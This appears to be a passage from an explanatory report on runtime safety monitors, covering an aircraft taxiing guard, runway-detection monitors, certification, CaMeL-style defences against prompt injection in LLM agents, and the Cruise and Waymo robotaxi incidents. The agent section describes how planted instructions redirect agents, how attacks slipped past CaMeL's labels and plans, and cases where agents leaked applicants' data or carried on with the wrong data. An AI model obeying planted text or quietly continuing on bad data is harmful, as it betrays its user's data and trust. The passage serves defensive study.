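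Suppose an aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline. It can drift sideways at up to 1.5 m/s, the guard checks its position every 0.5 seconds, and the fallback needs 3 m to stop the drift. Between two checks the aircraft can move 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 m, so

threshold = 10 − 3 − 0.75 = 6.25 m

If the aircraft is just short of 6.25 m at one check, it may be almost at 7 m by the next. The fallback then uses up the remaining 3 m. Any threshold above 6.25 m could let the aircraft cross the limit.

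This calculation assumes a perfect position reading. If the reading can be wrong by 2 m, an aircraft that appears to be 4.25 m from the centreline may really be 6.25 m away, so the threshold has to drop to 4.25 m. The guard will then also interrupt an aircraft that appears to be at 4.25 m but is really at 2.25 m, with 7.75 m to spare.

A network that meets Boeing's requirement would avoid these interruptions, because an aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline never appears more than 3.5 m away. With a sensor error of 3 m, however, the threshold falls to 3.25 m while the readings can reach 4.5 m, so the guard could interrupt a network that is working as required. In this example, such false alarms become possible once the sensor error reaches about 2.4 m.

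Slowing down leaves more room to recover. At half speed, the aircraft drifts at 0.75 m/s and needs only 0.75 m to recover, because stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed. Even with 2 m of sensor error, the threshold moves out to 10 − 0.75 − 0.375 − 2 = 6.875 m. At double the original speed, recovery would take 12 m, and no threshold could keep the aircraft inside the limit. This is one reason TaxiNet's guard has a "slow" command. Cofer adds that slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty.

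The guard also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If it used the same threshold in both directions, control could switch back and forth several times a minute when the aircraft was near 4.25 m, which ASTM calls chattering. A common remedy is to wait until the aircraft is well inside the threshold, perhaps at 3 m, before returning control.

All of these figures depend on assumptions about the world. If a wet runway increases the recovery distance from 3 m to 4 m, the threshold is a metre too far out, even if the program applies it perfectly. ASTM requires designers to work out when they can rely on the monitor and when they can rely on the fallback. The guard's guarantee holds only in conditions where they can rely on both.

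### Why the monitor is the weak point

Checking a position estimate is not obviously easier than making one, whereas checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting it. A monitor can check the network's estimate only if it has other information about the aircraft's position. Engineers may be unable to build monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network itself, which Cofer raises as a potential problem for the whole approach.

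TaxiNet's guard gets independent information from GPS and inertial sensors, which low sun and shadows do not affect. The edge-detection monitor is less independent because it also uses camera images, so fog or a dirty lens could cause errors in both the monitor and the network at once.

The network is still needed even though the guard already has an estimate of the aircraft's position, because the guard's estimate can be much coarser than steering requires. In the worked example, the guard can tolerate an error of 2 m, but a steering system with that error could not keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline.

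Many vision systems have no second source of this kind. A GPS reading, for example, can't confirm that an object in front of a car is a child. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) notes that the correct answer is often unavailable while a system is running, so monitors rely on indirect signs instead. Out-of-distribution detection, for instance, checks whether the input looks unlike the training data.

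*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the possible gaps with a network that reads traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain, the conditions the developers designed the system for. A rare European sign lies inside this domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers set up the training. A detector that only compares inputs with the training data can easily miss this last gap.

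TaxiNet's morning and afternoon tests involved a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between inputs and correct answers, p(y|x), stays the same. Images taken at four o'clock look different from those taken at nine, but the centreline means the same thing in both. Hodge and colleagues list other causes of distribution shift, including blurred cameras, loose mountings that vibrate, and more fog than the designers expected.

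An unfamiliar input is only a warning sign. A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on one that resembles thousands of its training examples. A monitor that rejects everything unfamiliar will therefore cause unnecessary interruptions and still miss some errors.

### Three monitors for a landing camera

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured both effects for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an answer as correct only if the box the network drew around the runway closely matched the true one.

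The system uses three monitors in sequence. The first uses the aircraft's recorded position and attitude to check that it is on a normal landing approach. The second measures the brightness, saturation, edges and disorder of each image, and rejects the image if any of these values is extreme compared with the training data. The third compares the values in one of the network's last layers with those the network produced when it found runways correctly during training.

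The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all test images. The last is the error rate among the images the monitors accepted, calculated from the other figures.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Landing approach | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
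| Network's internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. But the monitors also rejected images that the network had answered correctly, and these made up 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such systems are not yet available enough of the time for safety-critical use.

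The results in the last column are more discouraging, because the three monitors did only slightly better than random rejection. They rejected about 41% of the images, and the network was wrong on nearly 18% of the rest, compared with 20% before. The errors they caught amounted to 9.7% of all images, while rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 8%. The monitor that examines the network's internals was the most selective, and the network was wrong on 38% of the images it rejected.

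Dario and colleagues then degraded the test images with fog, blur, noise and excess brightness. The image-properties monitor rejected every image with severe excess brightness, which is reasonable because the network failed on 60% of them. It also rejected almost every image with slight noise, although the network was correct on 68% of these. With moderate "frosted" blur, the network failed on 39% of the images, and the monitor accepted most of these failures (33% of all images). The monitor inside the network did worse on most degraded images. With severe noise, the network failed on 82% of the images and this monitor caught only 5%. This monitor depends on the network's internal values, which the noise also disturbed.

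Monitors can achieve better results than these. Dario and colleagues chose a simple image check to illustrate the principle and judged each image separately. During a real landing, a system would receive many successive images of the same runway and could compare its answers across them. It would also need a more demanding fallback than TaxiNet's, because a landing aircraft cannot halt and may have to climb away and try again. Frequent false alarms would then create risks, as unnecessary stops can for road vehicles.

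### Certification by tracing

With a guard, an aircraft can use a network that engineers cannot certify in the usual way. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a failure in commercial aviation counts as extremely improbable only if it is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for over 100,000 years to log that many hours. Regulators therefore also examine how developers specified, built and checked the software.

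The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires developers to show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. It also requires development traceability, so the taxiing guard's rule to act at 4.25 m would need links to its code and tests.

Developers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. If some lines never run, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the program may contain an unintended function.

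Neither method works for a trained network. Its weights cannot be linked to requirements, as the bank's network showed, and Cofer points out that its lines of code cannot be either. The code is mostly the same multiplications and additions whatever the network has learned. A few images may be enough to run all of it, so testing can reach 100% coverage even if the network has learned only from morning images.

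### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" to fill this gap. It published guidance for comment in February 2023 and a second issue in 2024. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, has worked on a matching industry standard, ARP6983 (also ED-324). In 2023, Cofer outlined the process that the standard, then numbered AS6983, would require.

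Developers start by using the system's requirements to define its operational design domain and the data it needs. They have to show that the data are complete and representative of that domain. After training, they check three properties of the network:

- Generalisation: it responds properly to inputs that lie between its training examples.
- Stability: small disturbances do not cause large changes in its output.
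- Robustness: it behaves acceptably near the edge of the operational design domain.

They then turn the trained network into aircraft software by conventional methods and confirm that it keeps these properties on the actual hardware, because rounding errors can invalidate a proof about the original network.

Learning assurance replaces some of the links between requirements and code with links between requirements and data. If TaxiNet has to work in the afternoon, an auditor can ask for the afternoon images. This check would have revealed, before the network guided an aircraft, that it had been trained only on morning images. But the right images do not guarantee that the network learned the right thing from them. It might follow the edge of the grass instead of the centreline, and the data records would not show this.

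It is also hard to show that data are representative. Dario and colleagues used a collection of landing images created for exactly this task, but only 64% of its training images fell within the landing approach they had defined as their operational design domain.

Cofer expected the first approvals to go to networks whose failure would have only minor effects, and to small networks with a few measured inputs, such as those for collision avoidance. Formal proof or very dense testing could justify even the most critical uses of small networks, but large vision networks could not yet meet the requirements for such uses.

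The rules for these networks were still developing in 2026, and Dario and colleagues describe the safety standards as evolving. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has demonstrated automated taxiing with machine learning on a Cessna Caravan, in a joint project with EASA to establish what regulators should require. In the United States, the FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) addresses DAL A, the strictest level of assurance, which applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic.

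## An agent design that keeps untrusted text away from decisions

The guard on the taxiing aircraft can compare a network's estimate with GPS, but no instrument can tell whether a sentence in an email is information or an order. This is a problem for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email, files or a web browser on a person's behalf. An agent receives its user's request and the contents of the emails and web pages it opens as a single stream of text. If one of those pages contains a hidden instruction, the agent may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

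In 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a browser that carries out tasks on the web. Researchers manipulated it with prompt injection within hours, according to Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*. In June 2026 a researcher from OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of the main software security risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

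Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions or try to filter them out before the model reads them. Both methods stop many attacks, but neither is guaranteed to stop them all. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that even a filter that catches 99% of attacks is inadequate, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes CaMeL, a system that limits the damage planted text can do even when it misleads a model.

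### One model plans and another reads

Part of the design comes from the "dual LLM pattern", which Willison proposed in 2023. The pattern divides the work between two language models. The planner (the "privileged" model) receives the user's request and decides which tools to use. The reader (the "quarantined" model) extracts information from emails, files and web pages but cannot use any tools. If a web page contains an instruction to forward the user's mail, the reader cannot carry it out. It can only return text, which the planner never receives.

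In CaMeL, the planner writes all the steps in advance as a program in a restricted version of Python. The interpreter, which is conventional software, then runs the program, calls the tools and labels every value the program handles. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their origins.

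Before each use of a tool, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the planned action and the labels of the data involved. The policy either allows the action or refuses it and gives a reason. Neither the interpreter nor the policies contain a language model, so engineers can read and test them like other software.

### Sending Bob a document

Debenedetti and colleagues illustrate the design with the request "Can you send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting?" The user adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document. In simplified form, the planner might write this program:

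```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_reader("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The planner writes all five lines without seeing the notes. Suppose that everyone who attended the meeting can edit the notes, and that only Bob and two colleagues have permission to read the document. As the interpreter runs the program, it attaches these labels:

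| Value | Origin | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | shared notes file | people at the meeting |
| address | shared notes file, via the reader | people at the meeting |
| title | shared notes file, via the reader | people at the meeting |
| document | user's files, selected by a title from the notes | Bob and two colleagues |

In the second line, the reader must return something in the form of an email address. At the last line, the policy checks whether the address is on the user's list of trusted addresses and whether its owner may read the document. Bob passes both checks, so the email goes out without interruption.

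Suppose an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes with another one. The planner never saw the notes, so the program does not change. The reader returns the false address, which has the correct form. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that under the older two-model pattern, the agent would then send the document to the attacker. In CaMeL, the address fails the policy for sending email because it comes from a file other people can edit, is not on the trusted list, and does not belong to someone permitted to read the document. The interpreter refuses to send the email or asks the user to approve the address.

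An attacker might instead add an instruction to delete the user's files. However the reader responds, this has no effect because the program contains no line that deletes anything. The fixed program prevents unplanned actions, and the labels and policies catch suspicious data in planned ones.

### Tracing data through opaque models

Both models remain as opaque as the bank's network. If the reader picks the wrong address from the notes, nobody can say why, and CaMeL is not designed to explain the mistake. But the labels show which sources could have influenced the email. If the notes file is the only origin listed for the address, an investigator can rule out the user's calendar and inbox as its source.

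This is a form of operational traceability. CaMeL's interpreter checks the labels before an action, when it can still prevent it, whereas the bank's auditor consults the log after a refusal.

The labels record which sources could have influenced a value, whether or not they did. Bob's genuine address carries the same warning as a planted one, because both come from a file that others can edit. Nobody can tell which sentences in that file the reader relied on, so the interpreter has to treat everything the reader extracts from it as suspect. This makes the system more cautious than it would need to be if the model's use of the text could be traced.

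Labels can also go missing. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's interpreter could lose the "untrusted" label when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text. It also describes a subtler gap, in which a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low, and sends an email if it is still true. When the balance is high, the line that changes the variable never runs, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret. Sending the email then reveals that the balance is high, even though the email passed the policy check.

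Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that it rules out such gaps. The proof covers how the language tracks data, so it holds whichever language model the agent uses.

### Results on AgentDojo

CaMeL's main test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. Researchers run each task normally and then with planted instructions. The first version of the CaMeL paper, from March 2025, reported that the system completed 67% of the tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) quotes this figure.

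Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, give the published results for one model, GPT-4o, but don't state which version of the paper those results come from. In Debenedetti and colleagues' own evaluation, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an agent without it. Tokens are pieces of text, and developers usually charge for a model by the number it uses.

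Other researchers have since tested CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of the released code on all of AgentDojo, and Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policies. The models and set-ups differ, so the rows are comparable only within each study.

| Test | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a defence (Bhagwatkar and colleagues) | 83.0% | 57.7% |
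| GPT-4o with CaMeL, published result | 53.6% | 0% |
| CaMeL in *SecureClaw* | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, policies off (Garby and colleagues) | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

In the banking tests without the policies, only 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished ended in a successful attack. With the policies, no attack succeeded, but the number of completed tasks fell by almost half. Planning in advance had already prevented most of the attacks. Garby and colleagues calculate that about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack require an action that the planner would never include, such as a payment during a task that only summarises past transactions.

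AgentDojo's attacks are weak, so a 0% attack success rate on the benchmark is less impressive than it looks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also reached 0% with GPT-4o by having a language model remove suspicious instructions from everything the tools returned. Their agent completed 74% of the ordinary tasks, far more than CaMeL did. They concluded that the field needs harder benchmarks.

Some recent models resist these attacks without extra defences. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and found that none of 949 attacks succeeded against an unprotected GPT-5.5. They warn that this does not mean the model is immune, since attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model in a large public competition. CaMeL's structure is therefore a stronger argument for using it than its benchmark score, because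 the structure makes certain attacks impossible however persuasive the planted text is.

CaMeL also reduces task completion less as models improve. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They ran CaMeL without its policies, so these figures measure only the effect of planning in advance.

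### False content in a permitted flow

CaMeL cannot protect a user who asks an agent to act on information that is false. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. An attacker replaces the file with a false payment request. The money goes to the wrong person, even though the data moved from the file to the payment as the user wanted.

Garby and colleagues' agent failed in this way twice in 1,296 attacked runs. The CaMeL paper also recorded two successful attacks. One was a payment of the same kind, which Debenedetti and colleagues had excluded from the threats CaMeL was meant to handle. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's automatic check counted the quotation as a successful attack. A policy could block every payment based on a file, but it would also stop the agent from paying genuine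 bills.

Bob's case has the same weakness. If the attacker changes the document's title instead of the address, Bob receives the wrong document, and no policy would block this as long as he has permission to read that document.

The problem is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents. Because the planner cannot see the screen, it has to write instructions for every situation it can predict, such as a cookie notice that may or may not appear. Its programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The adapted design retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

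Each branch in the plan gives an attacker another opportunity. A fake cookie notice in an advertisement can lead the agent to click on it by following a branch that the planner wrote for real notices. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies are hard to apply to clicks, because a click may close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen, while a tool that sends email always does the same kind of thing. Foerster and colleagues tested other checks, such as asking a second model to confirm what was on the screen, but these cannot offer a guarantee.

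### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Some tasks cannot be planned in advance. If a user writes "do whatever Bob asks for in his email", the planner cannot determine which tools the program will need. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a search returns something unexpected, while CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program. In some tests, an agent that could not find the requested data returned data for a different machine or period, and the program continued anyway.

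The planner can even undo the protection. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, Garby and colleagues saw the planner solve this by writing a program that could call any of the tools, depending on the file's contents. The file's text still never reached the planner, but the file's author could now choose the agent's actions, which CaMeL is supposed to prevent.

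### Policies and approvals

Somebody has to write and maintain a policy for every tool. Tallam and Miller expect large companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Rules can also be too loose and let data out, or too strict and block useful work. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, still finds such rules difficult and is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about them.

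When a policy does not settle whether to allow an action, the software can ask the user. If Bob is a new client, the interpreter cannot distinguish his real address from an attacker's, since both come from the notes and neither is on the trusted list. Only the user can tell them apart, by checking. But people who see many such questions tend to approve them all. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and Willison adds that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. After a careless approval, the document would already have leaked, even though the records would correctly trace the leak to the notes file and the user's click.

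Tallam and Miller suggest asking for approval less often. An agent could read harmless data after a basic check and ask for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files. Only actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as bank transfers, would need the full checks and a stronger form of approval.

Garby and colleagues let the planner make some of these decisions. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, the planner can mark the payment details as acceptable for that purpose before anything untrusted reaches it. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with all its checks on, twice as many as CaMeL did with policies. The planner's permission to approve details also made the two false payments possible. When they withdrew this permission in tests with two other models, no attack succeeded, but the agents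 completed fewer tasks.

### Successors and products in 2026

CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs. In their example, a security team's rules allow an agent to disconnect a computer from the network only after a specialist has approved it. If the planner's program omits the approval request, CaMeL may detect the omission only after a long analysis of the incident. CaMeLoT translates the program into a simplified model of all the paths it could take and searches them for a violation, much as a verifier searches for a bad output from a neural network. If it finds one, the planner receives a description of the path and tries to repair the program. The simplified model includes some paths that could never occur, so CaMeLoT may reject safe programs.

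The plan can be checked this way because it is readable code, even though the model that wrote it is opaque. An engineer can link the approval rule to particular lines of the program, which restores some of the development traceability that neural networks lack.

CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically extend to teams of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a team in which one agent fetched data about job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. CaMeL protected each agent separately. The coordinator put a summary of the data into its request to the third agent, whose planner treated the entire request as coming from its user. An instruction planted in the data therefore reached the planner, which added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels.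 In their version of AgentDojo, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels.

FIDES, a related design by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), also labels data and enforces fixed policies. Its planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first, and the system hides untrusted results from the planner. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Developers can use it to have all content labelled as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes that apply the same method to coding assistants, with the aim of asking people for approval less often.

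Google has borrowed more loosely from CaMeL for its Chrome browser. The main model that plans actions in Chrome still reads web pages, which Google acknowledges leaves it vulnerable to prompt injection. Google says a second model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only a description of each proposed action and can veto any action that does not fit the user's goal. This arrangement is more like the guard on the taxiing aircraft than like CaMeL, but the critic is itself a language model, so engineers cannot verify it as they can a conventional guard.

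## Stopping as a fallback: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

CaMeL's interpreter can hold back a questionable email and ask the user, and the delay usually does no harm. A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, can also stop and ask a person for advice, but it does so in traffic. Two incidents in San Francisco exposed weaknesses in this fallback. In 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped after a collision but then moved again when it should have stayed where it was. During a blackout in 2025, many cars operated by Waymo, which began as a project within Google, stayed stopped for too long.

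### Minimal risk conditions

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules, *Order to Adopt*, define a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it must reach this condition by itself. Stopping is the obvious choice because a stationary car cannot run into anything, and a car, unlike a landing aircraft, can stop almost anywhere.

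The harder decision is where to stop. A car that stays stopped in its lane needs only its brakes, but it blocks traffic and ambulances, and another driver may hit it from behind. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to drive again, using sensors and software that may have just failed.

The word "minimal" is misleading. Koopman (2024), an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the definition requires a stable stop but not the lowest possible risk. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith wants the industry standard to set a minimum for what counts. He doubts that a car belongs in the category of vehicles that can handle their own fallback if it simply pauses in a busy lane, as no human driver would, until a remote agent answers.

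### The Cruise crash, second by second

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car waited at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal. Cruise later hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. The timeline below follows Koopman's reconstruction from Exponent's data and counts from when the Cruise car hit her.

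| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
| −7.7 | The car predicts that she will cross its lane and keeps accelerating. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the Nissan's lane. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking first. |
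| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses track of her. It recognises her only intermittently after that. |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The car, now at 19.1 mph, sends commands to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. The software classes this as a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop. |
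| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath. |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement. |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car gradually slows down. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

She survived with serious injuries. The car might have dragged her up to 100 feet if the spinning wheel had not triggered the degraded mode. A run-time monitor for poor traction thus limited the harm, although the software never recognised that a person was under the car.

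Cruise called the first impact unavoidable. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had braked the moment she entered its lane, although a human driver could not have reacted that fast. Koopman adds that the car had earlier warnings. At −4.8 seconds, its predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for a possible collision between two other road users. The car had also accelerated towards a person in a crosswalk because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to take care and slow down in that situation.

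### How the software chose to pull over

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the Collision Detection Subsystem, the part of the software that detected collisions and selected the car's response. In many cases the car would pull over, and in others it would remain stationary, depending on who else was involved, which part of the car took the impact and how severe the collision seemed.

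Such a rule makes sense if the inputs are right. A robotaxi can usually clear the lane safely after another car scrapes its side, but it has to stay where it is after hitting a pedestrian head-on. On 2 October the inputs were wrong. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and got its own position wrong. Cruise's summary describes the position error as a map error, which Exponent considered a contributing factor: the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

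Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense, but the design was inadequate for a person under the car. Just before the impact, the car's body hid much of the woman from its laser sensors. A left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software only briefly detected the legs and never classified them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

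Investigators could trace the dragging to a specific decision, so Cruise knew what to repair. It recalled the software on 950 vehicles and updated the subsystem. Cruise reported that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The recall report does not explain how the new version decides what to do. It also covers only the response to a collision, not the prediction that let the car accelerate towards a pedestrian or the tracking that lost her after the Nissan hit her.

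Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road tests before release would probably have missed it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets a minimum of 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Even at a rate of once in 10 million miles, the fault would have about a 1% chance of appearing in those 100,000 miles. But Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company's cars drive over four million miles a week, and in a fleet that size a fault this rare would appear about once every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

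Koopman's main lesson is that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. It should also wait briefly for a remote agent, even if waiting blocks the road. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had already begun to pull over. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged designers to make the cars clear the lane quickly.

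Cruise employees had dismissed the expectation that the car should track a pedestrian through such a crash as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman argues that such judgements must not replace methodical safety engineering, and that Cruise had probably removed its safety drivers too early. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that Cruise's remote staff did.

The recall changed only Cruise's cars. Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* describes a Waymo car that hit a metal barrier eight months later and also tried to pull over. The barrier hooked onto the car, and the car pushed it along, scraping five parked vehicles. Bauranov, a former aviation safety researcher, wants regulators to be able to order every robotaxi company to test for a dangerous behaviour once one company discovers it, as they do with airlines.

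### What Cruise told regulators

The car had recorded the dragging, but this information reached the authorities slowly. Cruise's remote staff first described the crash as a "minor collision". By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services. Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video without describing what it showed. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

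Cruise also had to file a written report with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, covering events before, during and after the crash. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, this report left out the dragging. A second report, ten days after the crash, also left it out, although NHTSA had received a copy of the video on the first day.

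Officials who hear only that a hit-and-run driver threw a woman in front of a robotaxi, which braked hard, have little reason to ask how the car's software decides what to do after a collision. Cruise's chief executive decided to keep the fleet running and called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". The California DMV could not properly question that decision until it knew about the dragging, which it says it first learned of from another agency. It suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. By then, cars with the same fault had been on the road for three weeks after the crash.

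Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive regulators, but the firm had interviewed only Cruise employees and contractors. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of submitting a false record with intent to influence the investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. It also had to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty under a consent order with NHTSA, and it amended four crash reports. General Motors eventually shut Cruise down.

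### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. A car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding. The agent does not steer or brake, and the car can reject the advice. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars. During the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests for confirmation piled up, and cars waiting for an answer blocked the streets.

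Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the CPUC that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual level, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service. It counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the others. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

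The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. It also said that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this figure apparently counts stops rather than cars.

The cause was unclear at first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* quoted experts who suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Smith considered two other explanations. The cars might have rejected all the advice they received, or Waymo might have sorted and assigned requests poorly when there were too many. Waymo later described a backlog, which is closest to Smith's second explanation. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents would then have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats every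 car separately.

Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and Koopman thought it should have suspended service as soon as they began having problems. The filing supports this view, since the cars handled most dark signals and Waymo suspended service almost an hour after requests surged.

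But the software also contributed, because Waymo had programmed the cars to wait until an agent answered. Citing a letter from Waymo, Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that cars are often built to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off to the side, if they cannot communicate with an agent in time. In the blackout, this second fallback did not keep the junctions clear.

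### A queue for 20 remote agents

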